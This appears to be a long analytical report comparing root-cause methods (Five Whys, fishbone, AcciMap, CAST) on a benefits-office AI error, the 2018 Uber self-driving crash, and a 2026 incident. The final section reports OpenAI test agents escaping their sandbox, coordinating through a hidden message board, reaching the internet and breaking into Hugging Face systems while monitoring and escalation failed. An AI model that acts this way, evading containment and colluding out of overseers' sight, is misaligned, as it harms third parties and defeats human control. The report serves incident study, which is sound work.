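Even a correct chain may lead to a remedy that people reject. A popular teaching example of Five Whys explains how the National Park Service could protect the Washington Monument by turning its lights on an hour later. The real case was at the Lincoln Memorial, where the lights attracted swarms of midges at sunset and workers had to wash off the remains. Turning the lights on later cut the number of midges by about 85 percent. But tourists who had travelled hundreds of miles to take photographs complained every day, and the change was reversed. Similarly, lowering the target at the benefits office without adding staff would give reviewers time to read letters but make applicants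 wait longer.

### Branching, checking and small incidents

Defenders of Five Whys can reply that many of these objections apply to a careless version of it. Serrat tells teams to record several answers in each round and follow all the plausible ones. At the benefits office, "why did the reviewer approve it?" has at least three good answers, each of which should get its own branch: she had not opened the letter, the system's summary was wrong, and no second person had to agree.

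Branching can, however, produce more answers than a team can follow up. If every question had three answers, five rounds would produce 3⁵ = 243 final answers. Serrat expects only about a dozen, so a team has to drop most of its branches along the way. Minoura's complaint was about what happens when a team doesn't drop them. A team that checks each answer before asking the next question can use the evidence to rule out branches and keep the number manageable. If its members only discuss the answers, the most confident or senior people may determine which branches are kept.

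The method is also quick, which matters for small incidents. Suppose the benefits system sends a weekly error report to a reviewer who has left. It goes to her because nobody updated the address, and nobody updated it because the leaving checklist doesn't mention it. The office can confirm each answer in minutes, and a larger investigation would be a waste. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) describes Five Whys as suitable for a "very superficial review of a simple problem" but unsuitable as a key technique for safety incidents in complex systems.

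Paradies, who sells a competing method, fairly asks how anyone can know that a problem is simple before solving it. A team doesn't have to decide this at the start. It can begin with Five Whys and switch to a broader analysis if a question has more than one supported answer, or if the same error returns after the fix. The wrongly stopped payment meets the first condition in the second round. It also did serious harm, which would justify a broader analysis even if the chain looked simple.

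### Drawing the case as a fishbone

JUSE, a Japanese union of scientists and engineers, credits Kaoru Ishikawa, a professor at the University of Tokyo, with inventing the fishbone diagram. Reshef's *Fishbone Diagram* dates the invention to 1943. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Cause and effect (fishbone)* (2022) dates it to 1968, which is also the year of the Ishikawa book it cites.

In the NHS guide, a team starts a fishbone diagram by describing the problem in detail, including who was involved and when and where it happened. The team writes this description in a box, draws an arrow to it, and adds at least four branches for the main categories of possible causes. It then adds possible causes to each branch, with smaller lines for the causes of those causes. Common categories are equipment, environment, procedures and people, but the guide tells teams to choose ones that suit their problem.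 The six categories of cause are a reasonable choice for an oversight failure.

```
  Personnel      Training       Workload
       \             \              \
        \             \              \
  -------------------------------------->  Payment wrongly stopped
        /             /              /
       /             /              /
  Procedural     Technical      Authority
```

The finished diagram mixes entries the team has established with entries someone only suggested. The NHS guide's example, about waiting times at a clinic, lists "lifts broken" and "bureaucracy" in the same form, although anyone could check the lifts and it isn't clear how to check for bureaucracy. The team should therefore mark whether each condition has been shown to exist and, separately, whether it has been shown to contribute to the failure, because a condition may have existed without contributing.

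| Branch | Entry | Was it the case? | Did it contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | The reviewer was tired | Guess: a colleague suggested it | Guess |
| Training | The course did not mention that earnings data can be out of date | Evidenced: course materials | Guess: she may have known anyway |
| Workload | The target left 2.4 minutes for a four-minute check | Evidenced: the target and timed reviews | Evidenced: reviewers opened far more letters on quiet days |
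| Procedural | The rules did not require a second opinion before a stop | Evidenced: written procedure | Guess: a second reviewer in the same hurry might have missed the letter too |
| Technical | The screen did not mark the letter as new | Evidenced: saved copy of the screen | Guess: nobody has tried a screen that does |
| Authority | Reviewers believed they could not leave cases for the next day | Guess: nobody has asked them | Guess |

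Four of the six conditions existed, but the team has evidence that only one of them contributed. The diagram is about why the office didn't catch the AI system's wrong recommendation, so it leaves out the out-of-date earnings data, which explains why the system made that recommendation. The team could draw a second diagram for the system's error.

The guesses show the team what to investigate next. The NHS guide suggests interviews, surveys, data collection and close study of how people do the task. Investigators can ask reviewers separately whether they may leave cases until the next day, then check the log for anyone who has. To test the screen, they can give similar files to two groups of reviewers, mark new letters for only one group, and compare how many letters each group opens. If both open the same number, the team should remove the technical entry from the list of contributing factors,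 although the office may still want to improve the screen.

Some teams instead vote on the most likely causes, for instance by putting coloured stickers on the diagram. Voting can help them decide what to check first, but it is a poor way to settle the cause because it measures what the people in the room believe or feel able to say. If the manager who set the target is watching, people may put fewer stickers on the workload branch than they think it warrants.

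The branches can also influence which causes a team lists. A team may feel it should fill an empty personnel branch, and "the reviewer was tired" is easy to think of. People are also less likely to mention a cause that doesn't clearly belong under any of the six branches, such as the supplier's refusal to change the screen. To reduce these problems, a team can leave a branch empty when it has nothing to put there. It can also list possible causes before naming the categories, which the NHS guide offers as an alternative.

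These objections are most serious when a team treats the finished diagram as its conclusion. A diagram used as a list of possibilities can correct the main weakness of a single Five Whys chain. The team that stopped at "she skipped the required check" would have had to consider workload before finishing, because the diagram had a branch for it. The team could then have applied Five Whys to the workload entry and found out how the manager had set the target.

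### Experiments on the methods

There is little experimental evidence on which methods find the right cause. *A Statistical Comparison of Three Root Cause Analysis Tools* (Doggett, 2004) analysed responses from 72 students who had worked in groups on three invented problems, using a different tool each week. The tools were the fishbone, the interrelationship diagram and the current reality tree. In an interrelationship diagram, arrows connect the possible causes, and the cause with the most outgoing arrows counts as the main one. A current reality tree starts from several unwanted effects and traces them back to a common cause by logical steps.

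The students found the fishbone much easier to use than the tree, and better than both the tree and the interrelationship diagram at identifying categories of causes. But the fishbone groups could seldom name a specific root cause, and only one group found a cause that was both specific and reasonable. Groups using the tree usually found a root cause, and in over half the cases it was both specific and reasonable, although they struggled with the method and needed more help. After counting the arrows in the interrelationship diagram, students tended to accept the result and stop thinking critically about it.

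The students were still learning the tools. Doggett also judged their answers by whether somebody could act on them and whether they sounded sensible. An answer can meet both standards and still be false, as "the reviewer needs retraining" might be at the benefits office. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a fishbone leaves a team with a wide list of causes than that the tree finds the true one.

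In *Diagrams or structural lists in software project retrospectives*, Lehtinen, Mäntylä and colleagues (2015) had eleven student software teams analyse problems in their own projects, once with an indented list of causes and once with a diagram in which a cause could connect to several effects. Teams found 107 causes on average with the diagram and 94 with the list, but the difference was not statistically significant. The kinds of causes were also similar. The clearest difference was that 7.5 percent of the causes in the diagrams explained more than one effect, compared with 3.5 percent in the lists.

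That diagram was a network rather than a fishbone. Lehtinen and colleagues report an earlier comparison by Bjørnson and colleagues in which teams found more causes with a network than with a fishbone. They attribute part of the fishbone's disadvantage to its tree structure, which forces a team to write the same cause in several places. At the benefits office, the high target might explain both the unopened letter and the reviewers' reluctance to ask a colleague for a second opinion. A network can show this with two arrows from the target, while a fishbone would have to repeat the target on two branches.

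More causes are not necessarily better ones, and the study did not test whether the causes were correct. Neither Doggett nor Lehtinen and colleagues compared Five Whys with a fishbone diagram, or checked whether fixing the causes stopped the problem from returning. Their experiments therefore don't show which method would better prevent another wrongly stopped payment.

### Blameless reviews in software teams

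Software teams often use these methods together. In the meetings Lehtinen and colleagues describe, team members list what went well and badly in a project, choose a few problems, and ask why each cause arose while somebody records the answers. Researchers usually recommend recording them in a diagram, but the companies Lehtinen and colleagues had worked with tended to use written lists. Many teams work in different places, and suitable software for drawing diagrams together was scarce at the time.

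Many software companies hold a blameless incident review after an outage or other failure, to get people to describe honestly what they did. Participants assume that their colleagues acted sensibly given what they knew, and look for conditions that would have led others to do the same. The benefits office would ask the reviewer what she saw on the screen, what she expected the letter to contain and how she decided which documents to open, rather than "why didn't you open the letter?", which sounds like an accusation. The office might learn from her answers that everybody on the team opens letters only when the system's confidence score is low, which it couldn't work out from the log alone.

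People may hold back even when little is at stake. Lehtinen and colleagues asked their students to rate whether team members had not dared to present all the causes they knew of. About 12 percent gave a rating above the midpoint after the diagram sessions, and about 18 percent did after the list sessions. A reviewer who fears for her job has much more reason to keep quiet. Peerally and colleagues point out that hospitals may promise not to blame anyone while disciplinary and legal processes continue, so staff can reasonably doubt the promise. They also think it wrong to ignore accountability for blatant transgression or neglect.

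A team that follows the rule of blamelessness also can't end a chain at "the reviewer skipped the check", so it has to ask what made skipping likely. This would have led the first team towards the target. But like NASA's requirement to continue until an analysis reaches organisational factors, the rule partly determines the answer in advance. If the reviewer had skipped letters on quiet days while her colleagues read them, a team that refused to consider her conduct might blame a target that had little to do with the error.

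When the failure involves an AI system, the team should ask separately why the system recommended the stop and why the overseer approved it. To explain the recommendation, the team should save the version of the system, the data it received and its exact output, because an update may make the error impossible to reproduce. If the system is a language model, asking it to explain its recommendation afterwards can't replace these records, because the explanation is a new output that may not reflect how the model arrived at the old one. To explain the approval, the team needs to know what the overseer could see at the time. An engineer who later finds the out-of-date earnings data in a database may think the error obvious, but the overseer saw only a summary that listed the man as employed.

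## Methods that analyse the whole system, applied to the 2018 Uber crash

In a Five Whys or fishbone analysis, how far back a team looks depends on the questions it asks. One team at the benefits office stopped at the reviewer and never reached the manager who had set her target. In AcciMap and CAST, investigators look at everyone who had some control over the outcome, including managers and regulators. Neither method is meant to end in a single root cause.

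### Mapping causes and drawing controls

Jens Rasmussen developed AcciMap in the 1990s. Investigators draw a set of levels, usually six: government, regulators, company management, operational management, the people and processes directly involved, and the equipment and surroundings. They put each contributing factor on the level where it arose and draw arrows to the factors it influenced. Unlike HFACS, which also has levels, AcciMap has no fixed list of codes to choose from, and its arrows show how a decision in a ministry or a boardroom affected the person at the controls.

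Nancy Leveson of MIT developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), based on her accident model, STAMP. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she wrote that the most effective models "will go beyond assigning blame" and help engineers learn about all the factors, including social and organisational ones. In STAMP, an accident happens because nothing kept the system within safe limits, which is possible even when every part works as designed. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2024) therefore wants engineers to focus less on making parts more reliable and more on constraining how the whole system behaves.

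The basic unit of the model is a controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation. A controller gives instructions, receives feedback, and acts on its picture of the thing it controls. The benefits reviewer controlled a man's payments by approving or overturning recommendations, and her feedback was a summary on a screen. The summary wrongly listed him as employed, so her picture was wrong too.

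CAST was one of the main subjects of Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*. The chapter on it in *Engineering a Safer World* covers these steps:

1. Establish the events just before the loss.
2. Define the system and the hazards involved.
3. Draw the control structure, showing who controls what, with which instructions and feedback.
4. Analyse the physical process and its safeguards.
5. Work up through the higher levels, asking what each controller did, what it knew, and why its action seemed reasonable at the time.
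6. Examine coordination and communication between controllers.
7. Trace how the system became more dangerous over time.
8. Write recommendations.

Asking why a decision seemed reasonable guards against hindsight bias, the habit of judging a decision by an outcome nobody knew when it was made. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* lists this bias as a common trap, along with "root cause seduction", the illusion of control that comes from assuming there is a root cause. Asking the question does not excuse the decision, since a negligent manager may also have had reasons.

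### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its driving software. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

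The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and the software and to take over in an emergency. Uber required operators to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, and to record unusual events on a tablet.

| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
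| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking for one second, gives no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer |

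The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Its software could not anticipate a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Vasquez's job was to catch such failures of the AI system.

Phone records show that the operator was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that her phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet had recorded no activity near the time of the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

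Uber had also removed several protections. The one-second delay was meant to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision, not just reduce its severity. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during self-driving because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars.

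### Which warning mattered

A rough calculation suggests that Vasquez could not have stopped in time even without the silent second, which looks like the obvious fault in the tools of oversight. Police found that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road. Stopping distance is speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so the car needed about 68 feet to stop from 43 miles an hour. It was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. To stop within that distance after an immediate alert, Vasquez would have had to reach full braking in less than a tenth of a second. Braking after such an alert might still have reduced the speed at which the car hit Herzberg.

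The warning that Uber had switched off could have helped more. According to the NTSB, Volvo's simulations put that warning at 2.5 seconds before impact. By the same arithmetic, Vasquez would have had about 1.3 seconds to look up and brake. In simulations where she did not respond, Volvo's automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

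Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and it had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British research centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard car of the same model, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. An investigator who recorded only "late alert" as the technical cause would have missed the alert that could have made a difference.

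### An AcciMap of the crash

The NTSB did not draw an AcciMap, but its findings fit the six levels.

| Level | Factors in the Tempe crash |
|---|---|
| Government | Arizona's governor allowed tests with a person in the car under few conditions |
| Regulators | The federal car-safety agency asked only for voluntary safety reports and did not evaluate them; Arizona's transportation department did not review test plans |
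| Company management | Uber's self-driving group had no safety division or safety plan, and had moved to one operator per car |
| Operational management | Supervisors rarely checked the video of operators |
| People and processes | Vasquez watched a show; Herzberg, who had taken methamphetamine, crossed away from a crosswalk |
| Equipment and surroundings | Volvo's warning and braking were off; the software could not predict Herzberg's path |

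The arrows are harder to work out than the levels. One might run from Arizona's lack of review to Uber's use of a single operator, since no state official had to ask how the company would deal with inattention. But this arrow is correct only if a review would have changed Uber's decision. There is some support for that from Pennsylvania, where the state published guidance after the crash asking for either a second operator or enhanced training in tests above 25 miles an hour. By late 2019, every developer testing there used two operators. Those developers also knew about the Tempe crash, though, so the guidance may not have persuaded them.

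Deciding what to leave out can be just as hard. The strip between the two sides of the road had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path, next to signs telling pedestrians not to cross. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. Investigators could not find out how Herzberg had reached the strip, and the NTSB did not list the bricks as a factor, which are both reasons to leave them off the map.

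### What each controller knew

CAST uses many of the same facts but asks what information each controller had.

| Controller | Missing information | Why its action may have seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Whether the operator was watching | Its designers feared false alarms and expected her to step in |
| Operator | That the software was tracking something it could not classify | She had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode |
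| Supervisors | What operators did, unless they opened the video | Vasquez had a clean record and a recent performance award |
| Uber's managers | An expert assessment of the risk of using one operator | The tablet had made recording events simpler, and one operator per car allowed more cars |
| Arizona | How Uber would manage inattentive operators | A person in the car may have looked like a sufficient safeguard |

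The reasons in the last column are not equally well supported. Uber explained the delay in braking and the change to one operator. The reason for Arizona is inferred from its rules, which required a written safety statement only for cars with nobody inside. The operator's reason is the weakest, because she denied watching the phone and so never explained why she did. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that usually works. That may well be right, but she also knew that Uber banned phones, and complacency from 73 trips does not explain why she put a show on before setting off.

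CAST adds most at its sixth step, coordination. The two controllers in the car, the operator and the software, depended on each other, but each lacked the information to detect when the other had stopped doing its part. Uber's designers left the hardest emergencies to the operator, but the software did not alert her when one began. A camera was filming her face, but nothing in the car used the footage to warn her or anyone else that she had looked away.

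Managers had some evidence of the problem, as Uber caught 18 operators on video breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Other operators probably broke the rule too, since the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report. Uber treated the cases as individual violations, whereas an analyst using CAST would ask why so many operators had found it possible, or tempting, to use a phone.

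The seventh step is to examine change over time. Uber made each decision for a reason, whether to avoid radar interference, reduce false alarms or record events more simply, but together the decisions left one person as almost the only protection against a software mistake. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a separate statement that the company had also become complacent, since it dropped the second operator when testing seemed to be going well.

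After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to run both systems together. The conflict was therefore solvable, but whether the original decision was careless depends on what the engineers knew about how hard it would be to solve, and whether anyone weighed that difficulty against the loss of a safeguard. Uber had nobody whose sole job was to make that comparison.

### The same facts under the six labels

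| Label | Finding | Did it contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | The operator watched a show although she knew the rule | Yes |
| Training | She had three weeks of training, which covered pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks | The NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge |
| Workload | She monitored a repetitive route alone | Probably, through monotony |
| Procedural | Uber had no safety plan and no regular checks on operators | Yes |
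| Technical | Volvo's warning was off, and no device reacted when she looked away | Yes |
| Authority | She could take control at any moment by steering or braking | No |

The table is quick to read and rules out two plausible explanations. If a company had responded to the crash only with a course on how the software worked, it would have addressed a cause the NTSB had excluded. The "workload" label is less helpful because it could cover two different problems. The NTSB found that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do, but Vasquez had not touched the tablet for the last 19 minutes. The extra task therefore seems to have mattered less than the lack of a colleague, who could have watched the road and might have discouraged her from using the phone by being there. Simplifying the tablet further would address only the extra task.

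Chiodo and colleagues coded the same crash with their five categories and found failures in all of them. Some of their codes fit the evidence well, but three are harder to defend. One that fits well is an interface failure, because the car allowed its operator to watch a video. This code directs attention to the design as well as to the operator.

Chiodo and colleagues list fatigue, citing the 19 minutes in which the safety driver had not needed to do anything. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. She had been off work for seven hours or more before each of her last two shifts, and had been driving for about 45 minutes before the crash. Chiodo and colleagues may mean the weariness that comes from passive watching, but they infer it from the situation rather than from anything she did or said.

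They also code the pedestrian as an "unexpected input", but she was unexpected only to the software. Uber trained its operators with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and operators said they often met people crossing away from crosswalks. Since the company knew about such pedestrians, the failure lies at least partly in how it managed a known limitation of the software.

Their code "insufficient reaction time" refers to the alert 0.2 seconds before impact. It is correct for an operator who waits for an alert, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road, which would have given her two to four seconds. Whether she had enough time depends on which task the coder assumes she had. CAST requires the analyst to describe the task before judging the time, which would at least make this assumption visible.

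### The probable cause and the courts

The NTSB named the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment". She had also failed to monitor the software, and the NTSB attributed both failures to distraction by her phone. It listed three contributing faults at Uber, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate way of dealing with their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing of the road and weak oversight by Arizona's transportation department as factors.

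This wording puts the operator first, although according to the evidence, any of several changes might have prevented the death. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash, and Volvo's braking would have avoided it in most of the simulations. In Uber's simulation, a later version of its software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. CAST does not require investigators to name one factor as the cause. The NTSB's mandate requires it to determine a probable cause, but it states that it does not assign fault or blame, and US law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages.

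Only the operator faced criminal charges. Sheila Polk (2019), the attorney for another Arizona county, reviewed the evidence because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, she found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but gave no reasons. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries a prison sentence of at least one year, according to ABC15. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. Under the plea agreement, the offence becomes a misdemeanour if she completes probation.

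Chiodo and colleagues write that both criminal and civil liability fell on the operator, and that the law did not hold Uber accountable "in any way or form". They are right about the criminal case, but Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family. The company therefore answered a claim over the death, although a settlement is not a court's finding of liability. Arizona's governor also suspended Uber's self-driving tests in the state eight days after the crash.

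The outcome still supports part of their concern. Because the guilty plea avoided a trial, no criminal court tested how much Uber's decisions had contributed to the crash. Anyone who read only the court result would find one distracted employee, and a short Five Whys chain might have ended there too. An account of causes cannot settle on its own whether she became a scapegoat, because that is a question about blame.

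### Time, data and access

The NTSB investigated the crash for 20 months. It had the software's record of the crash, video from inside and outside the car, phone and streaming records that police had obtained, interviews, and visibility tests at the site. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transportation department were parties to the investigation. Investigators needed the inward-facing video to measure how often Vasquez looked down, and Uber's data to learn of the one-second delay before the system alerted her.

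Sorting these facts under the six labels takes little time. An AcciMap takes longer because each arrow needs its own evidence. CAST takes the longest because the analyst must find out the reasons behind decisions, which people may have forgotten or have cause to hide. An analyst at Uber might have found it hard to question Arizona's officials, and an outside researcher would have needed the cooperation of both those officials and Uber's engineers to question them.

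The written analyses can also be long. *Causal Analysis Based on Systems Theory (CAST) in Complex Systems* (2024) devotes 50 pages to a single airline accident. Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?* describes Leveson's 2019 handbook on the method as a long read, but the best book on accident analysis that its author knows. Leveson says systems-based approaches are "orders of magnitude less expensive" than older ones, but she was speaking of safety engineering in general, where finding a flaw before a product exists can save a lot. Her claim does not show that a CAST investigation is cheap.

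A full analysis would take too many resources for most oversight failures. The benefits office could still use the control structure to examine one wrongly stopped payment. It would only need to diagram the reviewer, the manager, the software and its supplier, and ask what information was available to each.

### Use on AI systems, and the problem of long lists

Published uses of AcciMap or CAST on failures of AI oversight seem rare. The nearest recent work is mostly about preventing failures. A 2025 report listed by MIT, on software that supports clinical decisions at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, recommends new oversight roles, more active monitoring and better coordination with vendors. Such software need not use AI, but the recommendations concern the same kind of arrangement, in which a hospital depends on tools it did not build.

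Larwood and colleagues propose a related method for human–AI teams that are still being designed. Analysts diagram what the human and the machine each do, mark every point where they exchange information, list the ways each exchange could fail, and trace the causes and effects of each failure. For Uber's car, this would have led analysts to ask what the operator learns when the software suppresses braking. Unlike CAST, the method has the weakness that designers must imagine the failures, and they might have listed a missed alert without imagining an operator absorbed in a television show.

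A practical objection to all these methods is that they produce long lists of factors without ranking them. The Tempe crash yields at least ten, from a phone to federal policy, and a manager with a limited budget may not know where to start. A long list can also divide responsibility among so many parties that nobody acts.

The reply is that finding causes and choosing among remedies are separate jobs, and a short list can mean that someone chose early without saying so. Investigators can rank the items afterwards. For Tempe, they could ask which changes would have helped even with the operator looking down. Volvo's braking would have helped, according to the simulations. A second operator might have helped too, as might a chime that sounded whenever Vasquez looked away for several seconds. Uber's later requirement that operators sign the phone policy separately would probably have done little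 that night, because she already knew the rule.

This ranking depends on the test used. If factors were ranked by whether fixing them would also protect people from other companies' cars, Arizona's lack of review would move to the top and the disabling of Volvo's braking would drop. Uber could restore the braking itself, but only the state could require every developer to show how it would keep its operators watching the road.

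## How warnings were handled before the 2026 Hugging Face break-in

The car in Tempe alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before impact, but OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before AI agents from the company's own tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The alert came from a monitoring tool and concerned agents in the same kind of test. Staff investigated, traced the activity to the test, and let the test continue.

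The main source is the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. In July, the company was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran the models as agents in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI attributes this to the agents' attempts to solve the test, but that doesn't explain why the people guarding the tests failed to stop them.

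### Warnings from May to July

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board. Agents had been leaving notes for one another in a shared service that supplied them with software. It also saw internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI does not say what the team did about either.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

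The shared service went down late on 4 July under heavy use by the agents. The next day, responders found signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version running within five and a half hours of opening a security incident. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and an agent was on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

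OpenAI reports no alert of its own between then and the end of the break-in. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Responders did not find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere until after another internal alert on 19 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, so by 20 July the two companies had good reason to think they were investigating the same incident.

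### Sorting the missed opportunities

OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The table groups the missed opportunities under the six labels and separates the company's statements from inferences.

| Missed opportunity | Likely label | What OpenAI states | Inference | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: no known action on the sighting | Procedural | A team saw the message board and the disallowed internet access | The team had no clear rule for reporting such behaviour | Whom the team told, if anyone |
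| 27 June: the run continued | Procedural, possibly authority | On-call staff advised that it need not stop | No rule set out when a test had to stop | Their reasons, and who had the final say |
| 5–7 July: the tests resumed | Procedural | Leaders were unaware of the message board | The June findings had not reached them | Who approved the restart |
| 8–13 July: nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in | Technical | Monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on coding work | Research tests had too little of it | Whether staff dismissed any other alerts |
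| 19 July: more than five hours from the alert to the first stops | Technical, possibly authority | The times of both | Staff had no quick way to stop every run, or were unsure who could order it | How much of the delay they spent deciding |

Personnel, training and workload are not among the likely labels because there is no evidence about them, though OpenAI did not rule them out. The company names no individual, describes no lapse of attention, and doesn't say how many people were on call, how many other alerts they had to handle, or what training they had received about agents that communicate. It says its report focuses on technical lessons and that a review of how it responds to such incidents is still under way. The outside researchers who studied the agents looked only at 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*),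 so their work does not cover May and June.

Investigators would have reason to check the staff rosters, because 27 June, 5 July (Independence Day weekend) and 19 July all fell on weekends. The 19 July alert also came at 12:03 UTC, just after five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The timing could easily be a coincidence, since automated tests run at all hours and the on-call staff may have worked in another time zone.

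Workload also depends on the amount of material. According to Forlini, the outside researchers counted 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents, which would take one person about 194 hours to read at ten seconds each. No overseer could have followed the conversation live without software to filter it. But stopping a test did not require reading every message, and the responders of 27 June had found the message board without doing so.

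### The decision to let the run continue

The advice of 27 June is easy to criticise, but it is hard to classify because the on-call staff noticed the alert and the responders correctly identified its source. A test of hacking ability should also produce roughly this kind of suspicious network activity. The responders may have considered the alert explained once they knew it came from ExploitGym, but this is a guess, because OpenAI does not give their reasons.

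Knowing where the activity came from did not settle whether the agents should have been doing it. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit the weakness it is assigned, and OpenAI had not meant the agents to move through its network via a shared service. If a written procedure had required checking both the source of the activity and whether the test allowed it, the decision might have been different.

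The May sighting might also have changed how the on-call staff judged the alert. A message board in one test could seem like a curiosity, but a second report, a month after a team had seen disallowed internet access, is much harder to dismiss. If nobody had told the on-call staff about the May sighting, they lacked evidence the company already had, and the failure lies mainly in escalation. If they did know, their own judgment explains more of the failure. An investigator could find out by asking them whether they knew, before showing them the May report.

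The decision may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. On 27 June, as far as the responders could tell, the agents had harmed nobody outside the company, and stopping a run has drawbacks. Restarting the tests two days after 5 July is harder to defend, because by then responders had found a serious compromise of an internal system.

### An incident without a category

OpenAI offers the explanation that agents can behave in new ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". These are triage categories, which sort incidents as they happen and determine which team responds, whereas a root-cause taxonomy sorts the causes afterwards. A bad fit in either can lead people to the wrong remedy.

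The early July response shows how this might have happened. Staff opened a security incident, removed the shared login from new research work, closed the weakness they had found, and reported it to the software's supplier. This would have been a sensible response to an outside intruder, but the activity came from the company's own tests, and agents found another way out after the restart. A category for agents that work together to get around a boundary would have directed attention to the agents and to whether OpenAI should be running them at all.

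One reason not to give this explanation too much weight is that it suits the company, since it attributes the failure to novelty. The responders had also described the behaviour quite accurately by 27 June, even though they had no category for it. Some of the behaviour was not new either. OpenAI itself describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way its developers did not intend, as a long-standing problem.

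OpenAI also had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes it as a standard process for triage, investigation and external reporting. Employees could use it to flag an incident, but they may not have known whether it applied to a test like this one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has deployed externally, and only "in some cases internally". The model behind most of the break-in was a research prototype OpenAI never intended to release. The missing category therefore most likely left nobody clearly in charge, which would explain a slow or partial response better than it would explain a decision to carry on.

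OpenAI has since created a category for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against a model's instructions or goals. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how it tracks, investigates and discloses such cases, along with six reports of them. The new category will help with incidents that resemble July's. The next one that doesn't may again be left without a team to handle it, unless the rules also assign responsibility for incidents that fit no category.

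### The remedies as evidence of the diagnosis

Since OpenAI says so little about its staff's reasons, its remedies are some of the best evidence of what it thinks went wrong.

It is developing severity triggers, which define the behaviours that staff must escalate and the response to each. Examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, and the team had seen both kinds of behaviour in May. This remedy implies a procedural cause, that the rules did not tell people clearly enough when to escalate a concern.

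OpenAI also intends to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, impose containment or approve a restart. This suggests, though less firmly, that unclear authority was a cause, since people may have been unsure who could stop the run in June. But the company may just be writing down an arrangement that everybody already understood.

The most specific remedy is a time limit. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive an urgent alert about it and cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run had continued because nobody thought it had to stop.

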